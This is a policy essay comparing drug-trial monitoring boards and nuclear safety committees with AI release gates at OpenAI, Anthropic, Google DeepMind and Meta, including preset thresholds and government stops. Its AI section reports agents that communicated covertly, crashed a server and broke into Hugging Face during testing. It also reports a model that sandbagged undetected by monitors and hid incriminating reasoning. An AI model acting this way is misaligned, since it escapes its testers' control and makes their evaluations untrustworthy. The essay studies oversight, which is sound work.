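An independent body with no data of its own can still stop some projects. Two of the three ethics boards that GAO tested rejected its invented device after reading the papers GAO had sent, because they could see the danger in the plan. A body can also withhold approval until someone produces the evidence, as the NRC did before it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant restart, but this works only if its members know what to ask for. Even a fully independent body could not have detected torcetrapib's four extra deaths per thousand patients without the combined figures. A body also cannot review a product before use if a company doesn't wait for it, as when Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India before the companies' joint safety board had approved it.

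Insiders with full information sometimes report a danger. In CAST, the coordinating centre and the sponsor saw the danger first and took it to the board, but the sponsor was a government institute with no drug to sell. Thiokol's managers had heard their engineers' full argument, and the commission concluded that they reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. NASA's safety staff might have objected, but nobody invited them to the call, and at Marshall they worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

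The share of unsafe products a body stops is roughly the chance that it learns of a danger multiplied by the chance that it then objects. For example, a company board that learns of 20% of the dangers and objects to 80% of those would stop 16%. If its members were perfectly independent and objected to every danger they learned of, the share would rise only to 20%, while doubling what they learn would raise it to 32%. A group of plant managers that learns of 80% and objects to 20% of those would also stop 16%, but perfect information would raise this only to 20%, while doubling their willingness to object would raise it to 32%. This calculation assumes that one factor can be changed without affecting the other, which may be too optimistic, since managers may tell a stricter board less.

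The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that information matters more, but it does suggest which of the two is scarcer in each setting. Company directors and off-site nuclear boards mainly lack information, while contractors and on-site committees know a great deal but have more reason to keep quiet. Most of this evidence comes from a handful of investigated failures, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how much either would help.

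Drug trial committees usually have both, and they have produced the clearest stops. They also have a control group, which would be hard to copy elsewhere. The CAST board could use deaths in the control group to estimate how many would have happened without the drugs. There was no such comparison for Challenger, because the same launch could not be repeated on a warmer day to isolate the effect of the cold.

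## Preset criteria, defaults and overrides

An independent and well-informed body still has to decide how much evidence justifies a stop, what happens while the evidence is unclear, and what to do if those in charge ignore its decision. Rules written in advance can settle much of this, and they may affect how often a body orders a stop as much as its members' independence does. Nobody seems to have compared the two effects directly, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases and arithmetic.

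### Stopping boundaries in drug trials

Early randomised trials had no widely accepted numerical criteria for stopping, as Ellenberg notes. Today a monitoring committee usually has a stopping boundary, a limit that the trial's planners set before any results arrive. If the difference between the groups exceeds the limit at an interim analysis, the committee has a strong case for stopping.

Statisticians express the difference as a z value, which compares it with the typical difference that chance would produce. For deaths in two groups of equal size, z is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of the total number of deaths. In the torcetrapib trial, 82 people died in one group and 51 in the other. The difference was 31 and the square root of the 133 total deaths is about 11.5, so z was about 2.7.

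In a trial with one analysis at the end, the usual limit for the test statistic is 1.96, which it exceeds 5% of the time by chance alone. Each extra analysis adds another chance of a false alarm. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, applying the usual limit at every analysis raised the false alarm rate above 8% with two analyses and above 11% with four.

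The O'Brien–Fleming boundary brings the total chance of a false positive back to about 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. The table shows its limits for four evenly spaced looks in a trial that would end after 400 deaths.

| Look | Deaths so far | z must exceed | How often chance alone would do this at that look | Smallest split that crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
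| First | 100 | 4.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 71 to 29 |
| Second | 200 | 2.86 | 1 in 240 | 121 to 79 |
| Third | 300 | 2.34 | 1 in 50 | 171 to 129 |
| Final | 400 | 2.02 | 1 in 23 | 221 to 179 |

The required gap is 42 deaths at every look. After 100 deaths, that means more than twice as many deaths in one group as in the other, but after 400 it means only 23% more. Early counts swing widely, and late reports can change them, as they did in CAST. The strict early limits also leave the final one close to the usual 1.96, so allowing interim looks makes the final test only slightly stricter. The Pocock boundary, also described in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, uses a single limit of about 2.36 for all four looks. It makes early stops easier but would require a split of 224 to 176 deaths at the final look.

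Committees treat these limits as guides. In *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which tests antibiotics in premature babies, z must exceed 3.66 at the first interim analysis to trigger a stop for harm, but the board may also recommend ending the trial over unanticipated safety problems. Under the protocol for a British trial of clot prevention, *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a stop for safety "would not be based on any statistical criterion". A committee can also let a trial continue after its results cross a limit, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes sample wording that allows this.

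There are good reasons for this freedom. If the torcetrapib board had applied the same limits to harm as to benefit, a z of 2.7 would not have been enough to stop the trial halfway through. Most people would accept weaker evidence for taking patients off a drug that seems to be killing them. A boundary also covers only the outcomes chosen in advance. In LIGHT, the diet drug trial that ended early after its sponsor published interim results, the main measure counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. By the end there were 119 of these on the drug and 124 on placebo, but 39 deaths from other causes on the drug and 29 on placebo. The difference in other deaths could easily be chance, but a committee that looked only at the main measure would have missed it.

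Fleming and colleagues therefore want charters to set out principles rather than rigid rules. In *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues examined 13 charters and found that ten gave numerical limits with no further guidance on using them. The sample was small and far from random, partly because most investigators they asked for a charter didn't supply one.

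Preset limits don't necessarily lead to more stops. They prevent many false alarms, and most of the stops for benefit or futility that Stegert and colleagues traced happened without an analysis planned for that purpose. But a limit can make it harder for a committee to put off a decision. The VIGOR board saw a split of 79 to 41, which gives a z of about 3.5 and exceeds every limit in the table except the first. If the board had agreed on such a limit for heart problems beforehand, it would have had to explain why it was letting the trial continue.

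### Operating limits at nuclear plants

Nuclear operating limits leave less to judgement. American plants are allowed no leak of reactor cooling water through the metal that holds it under pressure, a small leak from unidentified sources, and a slightly larger one from identified sources. A reactor that exceeds any of these limits must shut down within hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/Safety by Intent #53*.

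Automatic stopping rules suit reactors better than clinical trials. An operator can restart a plant after a false alarm, but a trial is hard to resume once its patients and doctors have heard why it stopped. A leak rate is also usually easier to interpret than a difference in deaths between trial groups.

But someone still has to decide which limit applies. Workers can usually confirm a leak through the metal only when the reactor is shut down, so while it is running they tend to assign leaks to the two more lenient categories. As a result, the strictest limit, the ban on leaks through the metal, was the least followed. Only four of the 51 recommendations from the NRC's Davis-Besse task force suggested considering stricter requirements, and most concerned enforcing the existing ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists concludes that the rules were fine and the enforcement was poor. That seems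 to slightly understate the flaws in the rules, since a ban that staff can hardly check while the plant is running is partly a design problem.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose a body reviews 100 products, ten of them unsafe. The evidence clearly shows that 65 are safe and five are unsafe. It is unclear for the other 30, of which 25 are safe and five are not.

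In a hypothetical case, an oversight body reviews 100 products, 10 of which are dangerous. If the body has to prove that a product is dangerous before stopping it, it stops five of the dangerous products and misses the other five. If makers have to prove that their products are safe, it stops all 10 dangerous products but also 25 safe ones. The share of products it stops rises from 5% to 35%, although its members and the evidence are the same.

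The stricter rule prevents five unsafe releases and holds back 25 safe products. It is worth having only if one unsafe release does more harm than holding back five safe products. That is easy to believe of reactors but less obvious for drugs, because delaying a drug that works can also cause deaths.

The rate would probably fall below 35%, because makers who have to prove safety have a reason to bring better evidence. If they cleared up the doubts about 20 of the 25 safe products and fixed four of the five unsafe ones before review, the body would stop only 11 products.

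Many trial committees face the same harder burden that the NRC faced when it shelved its order to shut Davis-Besse. The trial protocol *An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women* asks the board to report "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" that a treatment is clearly indicated or contra-indicated, and suggests that stopping may require a z of at least 3. This standard is sensible for a treatment that is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the torcetrapib deaths would not have met it.

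The LIGHT trial had different standards of proof for approving the drug and for stopping the trial because of harm. The FDA would consider approval if the first quarter of the data ruled out a doubling of the risk of heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. The trial would stop for harm only if the data crossed a separate boundary, which Fleming and colleagues don't give. There were 94 of these events in that first quarter. If the boundary was as strict as the first O'Brien–Fleming limit and the two groups were equal in size, 53 or fewer events on the drug would have ruled out a doubling with the usual 95% confidence, and 67 or more would have crossed the boundary for harm. With 54 to 66, the drug's risk would have been too uncertain for approval, but the evidence of harm would not have been strong enough to stop the trial.

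The actual number was 35, so the drug passed easily. The gap between the two standards is reasonable, because trials are run to settle doubts and their patients have agreed to take part in an experiment. So a body that decides on sales should stop a drug far more often than one that decides whether to continue a trial, even if both see the same figures.

### The Fermi reactor

A stop also works only if the people who want to go ahead don't override it. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, later called Fermi 1. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported internally that there was too little information to give assurance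 that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". The committee was unsure that the companies could resolve its concerns on their schedule, and it recommended that the commission expand its own experiments first.

The commission didn't have to publish this advice. One of its members, Thomas Murray, told the congressional committee overseeing the commission about the advice, and the committee demanded the report. The commission offered to hand it over only if Congress kept it confidential, and Congress refused. The commission also turned down a request from Michigan's governor. On 2 August it voted three to one, with Murray dissenting, to let construction begin. It called the permit conditional because the companies would have to settle the safety questions before getting an operating licence.

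The commission had a case, since a reactor is no danger to anyone until it contains fuel and starts up. But the conditional permit delayed the difficult decision until after the company had paid for the building, when refusing a licence would be harder and much more expensive.

Labour unions challenged the permit but failed to stop construction. Congress then objected to the secrecy of the committee's reports. The commission argued that publication might discourage its advisers from being candid. In a 1957 study, congressional staff replied that it was unreasonable to assume experts would change their findings merely because the public could read them. That September, U.S. Congress' *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) gave the committee its own legal basis. The law required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made its reports public except where they contained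 classified material.

The commission could still overrule its advisers, but now the public and the reactor's insurers could read the advice it was rejecting. In 1959 the committee said that a proposed plant at Piqua, Ohio, needed a more substantial containment system before it could be considered free of undue public hazard, and the applicant agreed to install one. The applicant might have agreed even if the advice had been private, so the case is only weak evidence that publicity helped.

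Fermi 1 suffered fuel damage in 1966, according to NRC records. Ten years earlier, the advisers had said that they lacked information, not that they expected such an accident, so the damage doesn't show that they were right. In December 1969 the same committee advised that the reactor could resume limited operation without undue risk.

### Reporting rejected advice

Britain requires nuclear operators to report overrides of their safety committees to the regulator. Every licensed nuclear site must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the operator's business. If an operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even partly, condition 13(10) of the standard licence requires it to notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as soon as practicable and explain why (ONR, *Licence condition handbook*, 2017).

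The duty begins when the operator intends to reject the advice, so ONR should often hear of it in time to intervene. But the condition doesn't require the operator to wait for a reply. Other parts of the licence make it harder for the operator to avoid the rule by weakening the committee. The operator can't change the committee's terms of reference without ONR's approval, and ONR can have a member removed.

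The condition applies only to "advice". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* for this condition defines advice as any point that could seriously affect nuclear safety or break the licence if ignored. An operator can reject the committee's other points without telling anyone. It could therefore treat awkward advice as a mere comment, but it must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, so an inspector could notice.

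The guide also tells inspectors to check that the committee isn't asked to approve or endorse anything, because that could undermine its advisory role. The committee can still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. So the British committee has no formal veto, but managers who overrule it must write to ONR, which licenses the site. If ONR published how many of these letters it received and how many times committees gave advice, outsiders could calculate how often that advice was followed.

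Some Dutch trials similarly require a sponsor that departs from the board's advice to send the advice, and its reasons for departing from it, to the ethics committee that reviews the trial. Examples are *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, a trial in intensive care, and *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, a trial in teenagers with bowel disease. This requirement seems far from universal. Among the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined, four required someone to inform ethics committees after a recommendation, and two provided for telling regulators.

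### Two sponsors that released early results

A sponsor can also undermine a committee by publishing results the committee wanted to keep confidential, as LIGHT's sponsor did on the day the committee advised confidentiality. The trial had enrolled about 9,000 people and was meant to run until it had recorded 378 of the events in its main measure. The sponsor released results from the first quarter of those events in a filing with the US financial regulator, whose rules didn't require the disclosure.

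Those results put the risk on the drug at 0.59 times the risk on placebo. By the time the trial ended early, with 64% of the planned events, the figure was 0.95. The steering committee had recommended ending the trial because of the release, and the sponsor then needed a new one to show that the drug was safe. That was a real burden, but the FDA had already approved the drug using the early data. The committee could do little more, since its recommendation went to the sponsor that had ignored it.

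On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial, using data up to 17 February. The trial's oversight board had already seen another month of data, which put the figure at 75%, and thought it could fall to 69% once the company had examined 33 possible cases. That night the board wrote to the company and government officials that AstraZeneca had chosen the figure that was "the most favorable for the study". The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) quotes the letter, which the Washington Post had obtained.

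The government had appointed the board's 11 members, and a government research institute made their concern public within hours, in a statement that Fortune (2021) called highly unusual. AstraZeneca promised a full analysis within 48 hours. That analysis put the figure at 76%, slightly above the board's range, so the company had overstated its result only slightly. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers, accused the board of "extraordinary behavior" that could damage confidence in vaccines. The board's objection was still sound, because it concerned the company's use of old data when newer, less flattering data existed.

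The board had argued with the company in private for weeks. Making the dispute public led to a fuller analysis within days. The LIGHT committee had no comparable way to go public, which probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than any difference between their members.

### Members' legal risk and the case for a mediator

Members usually can't speak out on their own because their contracts bind them to confidentiality, typically for a long time after the trial ends. A member who publicly corrects a sponsor therefore risks a lawsuit. One of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined bars members from making any public announcement about their recommendations or the sponsor's final decision. If the committee and the sponsor can't agree, the charter allows the committee to disband, which removes the objectors without informing the public.

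Sponsors can agree to cover members' legal costs, but only one of the 13 charters mentions this. Fleming and colleagues say that sponsors often offer this protection only when members ask, and that federal law bars the National Institutes of Health from offering it to outsiders. Their model wording covers claims by third parties, such as patients, but excludes claims by the sponsor, so it would not help a member whom the sponsor sued for speaking out.

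*The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)* reports that lawsuits against board members are rare, with none known to have succeeded. The network still found that concern about liability was a barrier to recruiting qualified members. This concern probably deters mainly people from outside the university running the trial, because a university generally covers its own staff.

Fleming and colleagues suggest a mediator for disputes over what a sponsor tells the public or leaves out. Both sides would explain their case in confidence to an expert they considered impartial, who would then give an opinion on what the public should be told. A professional society, a scientific academy or an industry trade association could choose the mediator. Sponsors would have a reason to take part because doing so would help their reputation for honest science.

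The proposal would help most when both sides act in good faith but disagree about the statistics. A sponsor that wanted to mislead people could refuse to take part, unless it had agreed to mediation in the committee's contract before the trial began. The mediator's opinion would also have little effect if the sponsor could keep it secret. One charter in Eckstein and colleagues' sample provides for an outside arbitrator, so an advance agreement is possible.

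### Whether publicity makes advisers cautious

The Atomic Energy Commission's worry about candour had some support outside the commission. At the 1957 hearings, an insurance executive who favoured a strong committee feared that public reports would discourage people from serving on it. There is also some evidence that publicity makes people less willing to object, since public dissent on Chinese boards is rarer than dissent in the private Israeli minutes.

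But Chinese directors dissent as individuals, and this harms their companies. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards published one report in the name of the whole group and kept its discussions private. The committee defended this arrangement in a letter to the commission's chairman, *Immunity from Subpoena for Members and Records* (1968). It said that applicants, staff and members might speak less freely if their preliminary material could become public, and that forcing members to testify would "cripple the Committee". It did not ask Congress to make its final reports secret again.

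Publishing the advice but not the discussion seems a good compromise. Those in charge can't hide that they overruled the committee, and members can still change their minds or ask naive questions in private. But a single report can conceal disagreement among members. The reactor committee's rules barred members from expressing individual views beyond those in the report, so if a member had thought the advice too weak, the public could have learned of it only from the report.

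## AI release gates

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its advice or discussions. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to discuss its record, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later disclosed two delay requests in court, but most of the other pauses and restrictions on record came from company managers or the US government.

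### Who can block a release

OpenAI has two review bodies, and the weaker one does most of the reviewing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each major model before release for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses their report to judge whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold. It then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Much like an on-site nuclear board, the group is well informed, but its members answer to the person they advise.

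The Safety and Security Committee sits above the group. Under the framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware give the committee itself the power to halt a release, though the California Attorney General describes this approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the company's restructuring. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but they do entitle him to attend the company's board meetings and to see the information its directors receive about AI safety.

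The committee has become more independent since the board created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left later that year. Kolter sits only on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but in November 2025 the other three members were also directors of the company. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, and the foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other members haven't changed, two of the five now have no vote on that board.

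The nonprofit's board presumably chooses the committee's members. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors who were serving that September. One of the six is Adam D'Angelo, who has been on the committee since 2024 and runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer.

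The California agreement requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. This is a good rule, but nobody can check directors' motives. A ban on directors running a customer company or owning part of a supplier would be easier to enforce, as a ban on owning Merck shares would have been for the board of the Vioxx trial.

At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* judge whether a model is safe enough to release, under the 2025 version of that policy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust can elect a majority of the directors, so it could eventually replace a board that released unsafe models, but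 it has no known vote on any single release. It can also comment publicly, as it did in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

Anthropic's stock market filing identified who could pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. In February 2026, Anthropic softened its promise to pause development if it found certain dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The company keeps old versions of its safety goals online in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so outsiders can see when a goal changes.

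Google DeepMind and Meta have published less about who decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a company governance body to approve the safety case for models that reach certain capability levels, but it doesn't name the members. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Neither framework provides for an outside body that could overrule these decisions.

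The table scores each body on five features. "Not public" means that the company hasn't disclosed enough to judge.

| Body | Independence | Information | Overlap | Preset criteria | Cost of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Weak: the chief executive appoints it | Strong: sees all the test reports | Complete | Partial: thresholds, but no safeguards set for Critical models | Low: the chief executive can decide without it |
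| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partial: directors, some with business ties | Partial: can demand reports, but has no known staff | Large: probably three of five members | Partial: the same thresholds, though it can be stricter | High on paper; contract not public |
| Anthropic's executives | Weak | Strong | Complete | Partial: loosened in 2026 | None: they make the decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Strong: no shares | Partial: hears of decisions before release | None known | None known for releases | Indirect: it could replace directors |
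| Google DeepMind's governance body | Not public | Not public | Not public | Partial: capability levels | Not public |
| Meta's leadership team | Weak | Probably strong | Complete | Partial: risk thresholds | None: it makes the decision |

A typical drug trial committee is highly independent and well informed, but no AI body in the table is both. The people who know most about a model work for the company, and the more independent bodies rely on what those people report.

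### The record so far

In the earliest known case, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 about what seems to be the same episode. She said the model didn't pose a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against OpenAI, so she had little reason to play down the danger. If she is right, the board would probably have approved the test. But Microsoft made the decision itself, and the board has little control over future models if a partner can ignore it.

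The safety committee's two delay requests are the only known cases of an AI company's standing safety body stopping a release. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back, and that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. The two requests are better evidence of power than exists for most nuclear boards or corporate risk committees, because a formal request to delay suggests that managers wanted to release the model sooner.

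OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It also hasn't disclosed how many reviews the committee has done, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often reviews lead to a delay.

OpenAI's most serious known failure involved models it hadn't released. In the spring of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began using an improvised message board to communicate during training and testing. Not For Private Gain recounts what followed. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible.

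The staff missed a chance to stop this release. They had a warning and underestimated it, much as the engineers at Davis-Besse did with the clogged filters. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier signs, so it may also have missed a chance to stop the release, or never had one.

After the attack, managers paused some training for two weeks. On 6 August they concluded from tests of an unreleased model, Astra, that they could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. At this level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

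During the partial pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing the pause.

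OpenAI made these decisions itself. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's announcements about the pause and the release don't mention the safety committee. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate would have made the final decision.

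The preset threshold probably helped cause the pause, since the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached that level, but it had not yet specified any safeguards. Within a few weeks, while it was waiting to release Astra, it wrote the new requirements and judged whether the model met them. Brianna Rosen, a security researcher quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, said that an effective strategy for pacing development "cannot be improvised during a crisis".

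OpenAI's test results suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did.

Restricting a release has become an alternative to stopping it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each done this with restrictions they chose themselves. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released one model in two forms in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research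 can apply for Mythos.

These restrictions are conditions, so they shouldn't count as stops. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

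### Stops by governments

The firmest stop of 2026 came from the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The government's influence on OpenAI was less direct. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported a request based on security concerns, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. The decision was formally OpenAI's, but a request from a government that can force a withdrawal is hard to refuse, so this was close to a release veto in the broad sense.

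Neither case shows whether the government was right. Unclear criteria also make a review much less effective at getting makers to fix problems in advance, because they can't tell what to fix.

In August 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict access to its market and fine developers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). These powers are too new for a meaningful rate of use. The same page describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The bill would leave open who should order a shutdown.

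### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will also require them to publish a framework, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

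None of these provisions requires anyone's approval before a release. They mainly give managers more reason to follow their own rules. Not For Private Gain points out that California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation. That is a tiny sum for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, though the publicity might hurt more.

Such a law can also encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models in use outside the company and leaves out the commitment to halt development of Critical models. If only the new framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework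 without being fined.

Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did. How much they help will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did for the factories in Gujarat. OpenAI has asked California to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Where the comparison with drugs and reactors fails

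A committee of part-time directors can't study each AI model as closely as a drug trial committee studies a drug. A trial committee can follow one product for years, but OpenAI released Astra four weeks after it began to suspect the model was Critical. The Preparedness Framework relies partly on automated tests because the company now releases models so often. The committee's experience with earlier models is of limited help, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber ability, one level below Astra.

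AI models can also do harm before release. A committee that reviewed only public launches would have had no say in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Reactors are a better comparison than most consumer products, because a reactor becomes dangerous when the operator fuels and starts it, even before it sells any electricity.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may also be able to behave better because it is being evaluated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings don't show that Astra deceives testers without instructions, but they make its good test results less reassuring. For example, a model would also have left the surrounding systems alone in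 the Hugging Face simulation if it had recognised the simulation as a trap.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the release is irreversible because anyone can keep a copy. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models. By contrast, Merck could withdraw Vioxx, and Anthropic could withdraw two models because it controlled access to them. If a dangerous model did $10 million of damage a week, withdrawing it after three weeks would limit the damage to $30 million, but copies that stayed in use for two years would do more than $1 billion of damage.

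The lack of an agreed measure of harm is the hardest difference to deal with. A trial committee can compare deaths in two groups, but AI reviewers have no equivalent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reviewers can't wait for such an event, so they have to estimate the risk from a model's abilities and safeguards. The Dukakis Institute, a policy group, notes that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold itself and that its own staff apply it. Outsiders can't tell whether it matches another company's highest level. Without an agreed measure, stop rates are hard to compare between companies, and missed stops are hard to identify unless something goes badly wrong.

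### The case for company gates and for outside ones

The main arguments for company gates are speed and information. OpenAI's managers announced a pause the day after they concluded that Astra might be Critical, and they didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. At Davis-Besse, the NRC spent months gathering evidence and then let the plant keep running. A company can also see models that outsiders don't know exist. It can hold back one risky ability while releasing the rest, whereas the export-control action took two models off the market entirely.

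But the company loses money when it delays a model, while other people bear much of the harm from a dangerous one. Competition makes this worse. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, but the company itself would decide whether it had met most of those conditions.

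The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for outside rules. OpenAI's Altman called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation. He wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Both companies could benefit from rules that also slow their competitors. But competition is also a reason to think voluntary restraint is fragile, since a cautious company can lose customers to a careless one.

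Christiano joined the safety committee even though he said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The stronger case is for using both company reviewers and outside approval. Company reviewers are better placed to handle the many ordinary releases and anything urgent. Outside approval is most valuable for the few decisions where a company has most to gain from going ahead and a mistake is hardest to undo, such as releasing a Critical model or publishing its weights. An outside body would need access to the company's tests, or it would be as poorly informed as many corporate boards.

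### Design choices for AI gates

The first approval should come before a company uses a powerful model internally, because the Hugging Face attack came from models still in testing. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before staff could use it. For models that might be Critical, the safety committee should also have to approve internal use and, later, release. If the committee does nothing, the model should stay on hold. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was much firmer once the company had to justify restarting the plant.

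Companies should write the conditions for ending a pause before they need to pause. The Astra threshold specified when OpenAI should slow down but not what would make it safe to continue. A useful rule would list the tests, the results required and the people who must confirm them. The committee could still hold back a model because of an unforeseen danger, as trial committees can.

The committee also needs its own source of information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so the committee seems to depend on the company's safety teams. OpenAI broke up one of those teams in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, though the company disputes this. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations,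 including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. If the committee could order tests from such assessors without telling managers, the assessors could fill the role that the independent statistician has on a drug trial committee.

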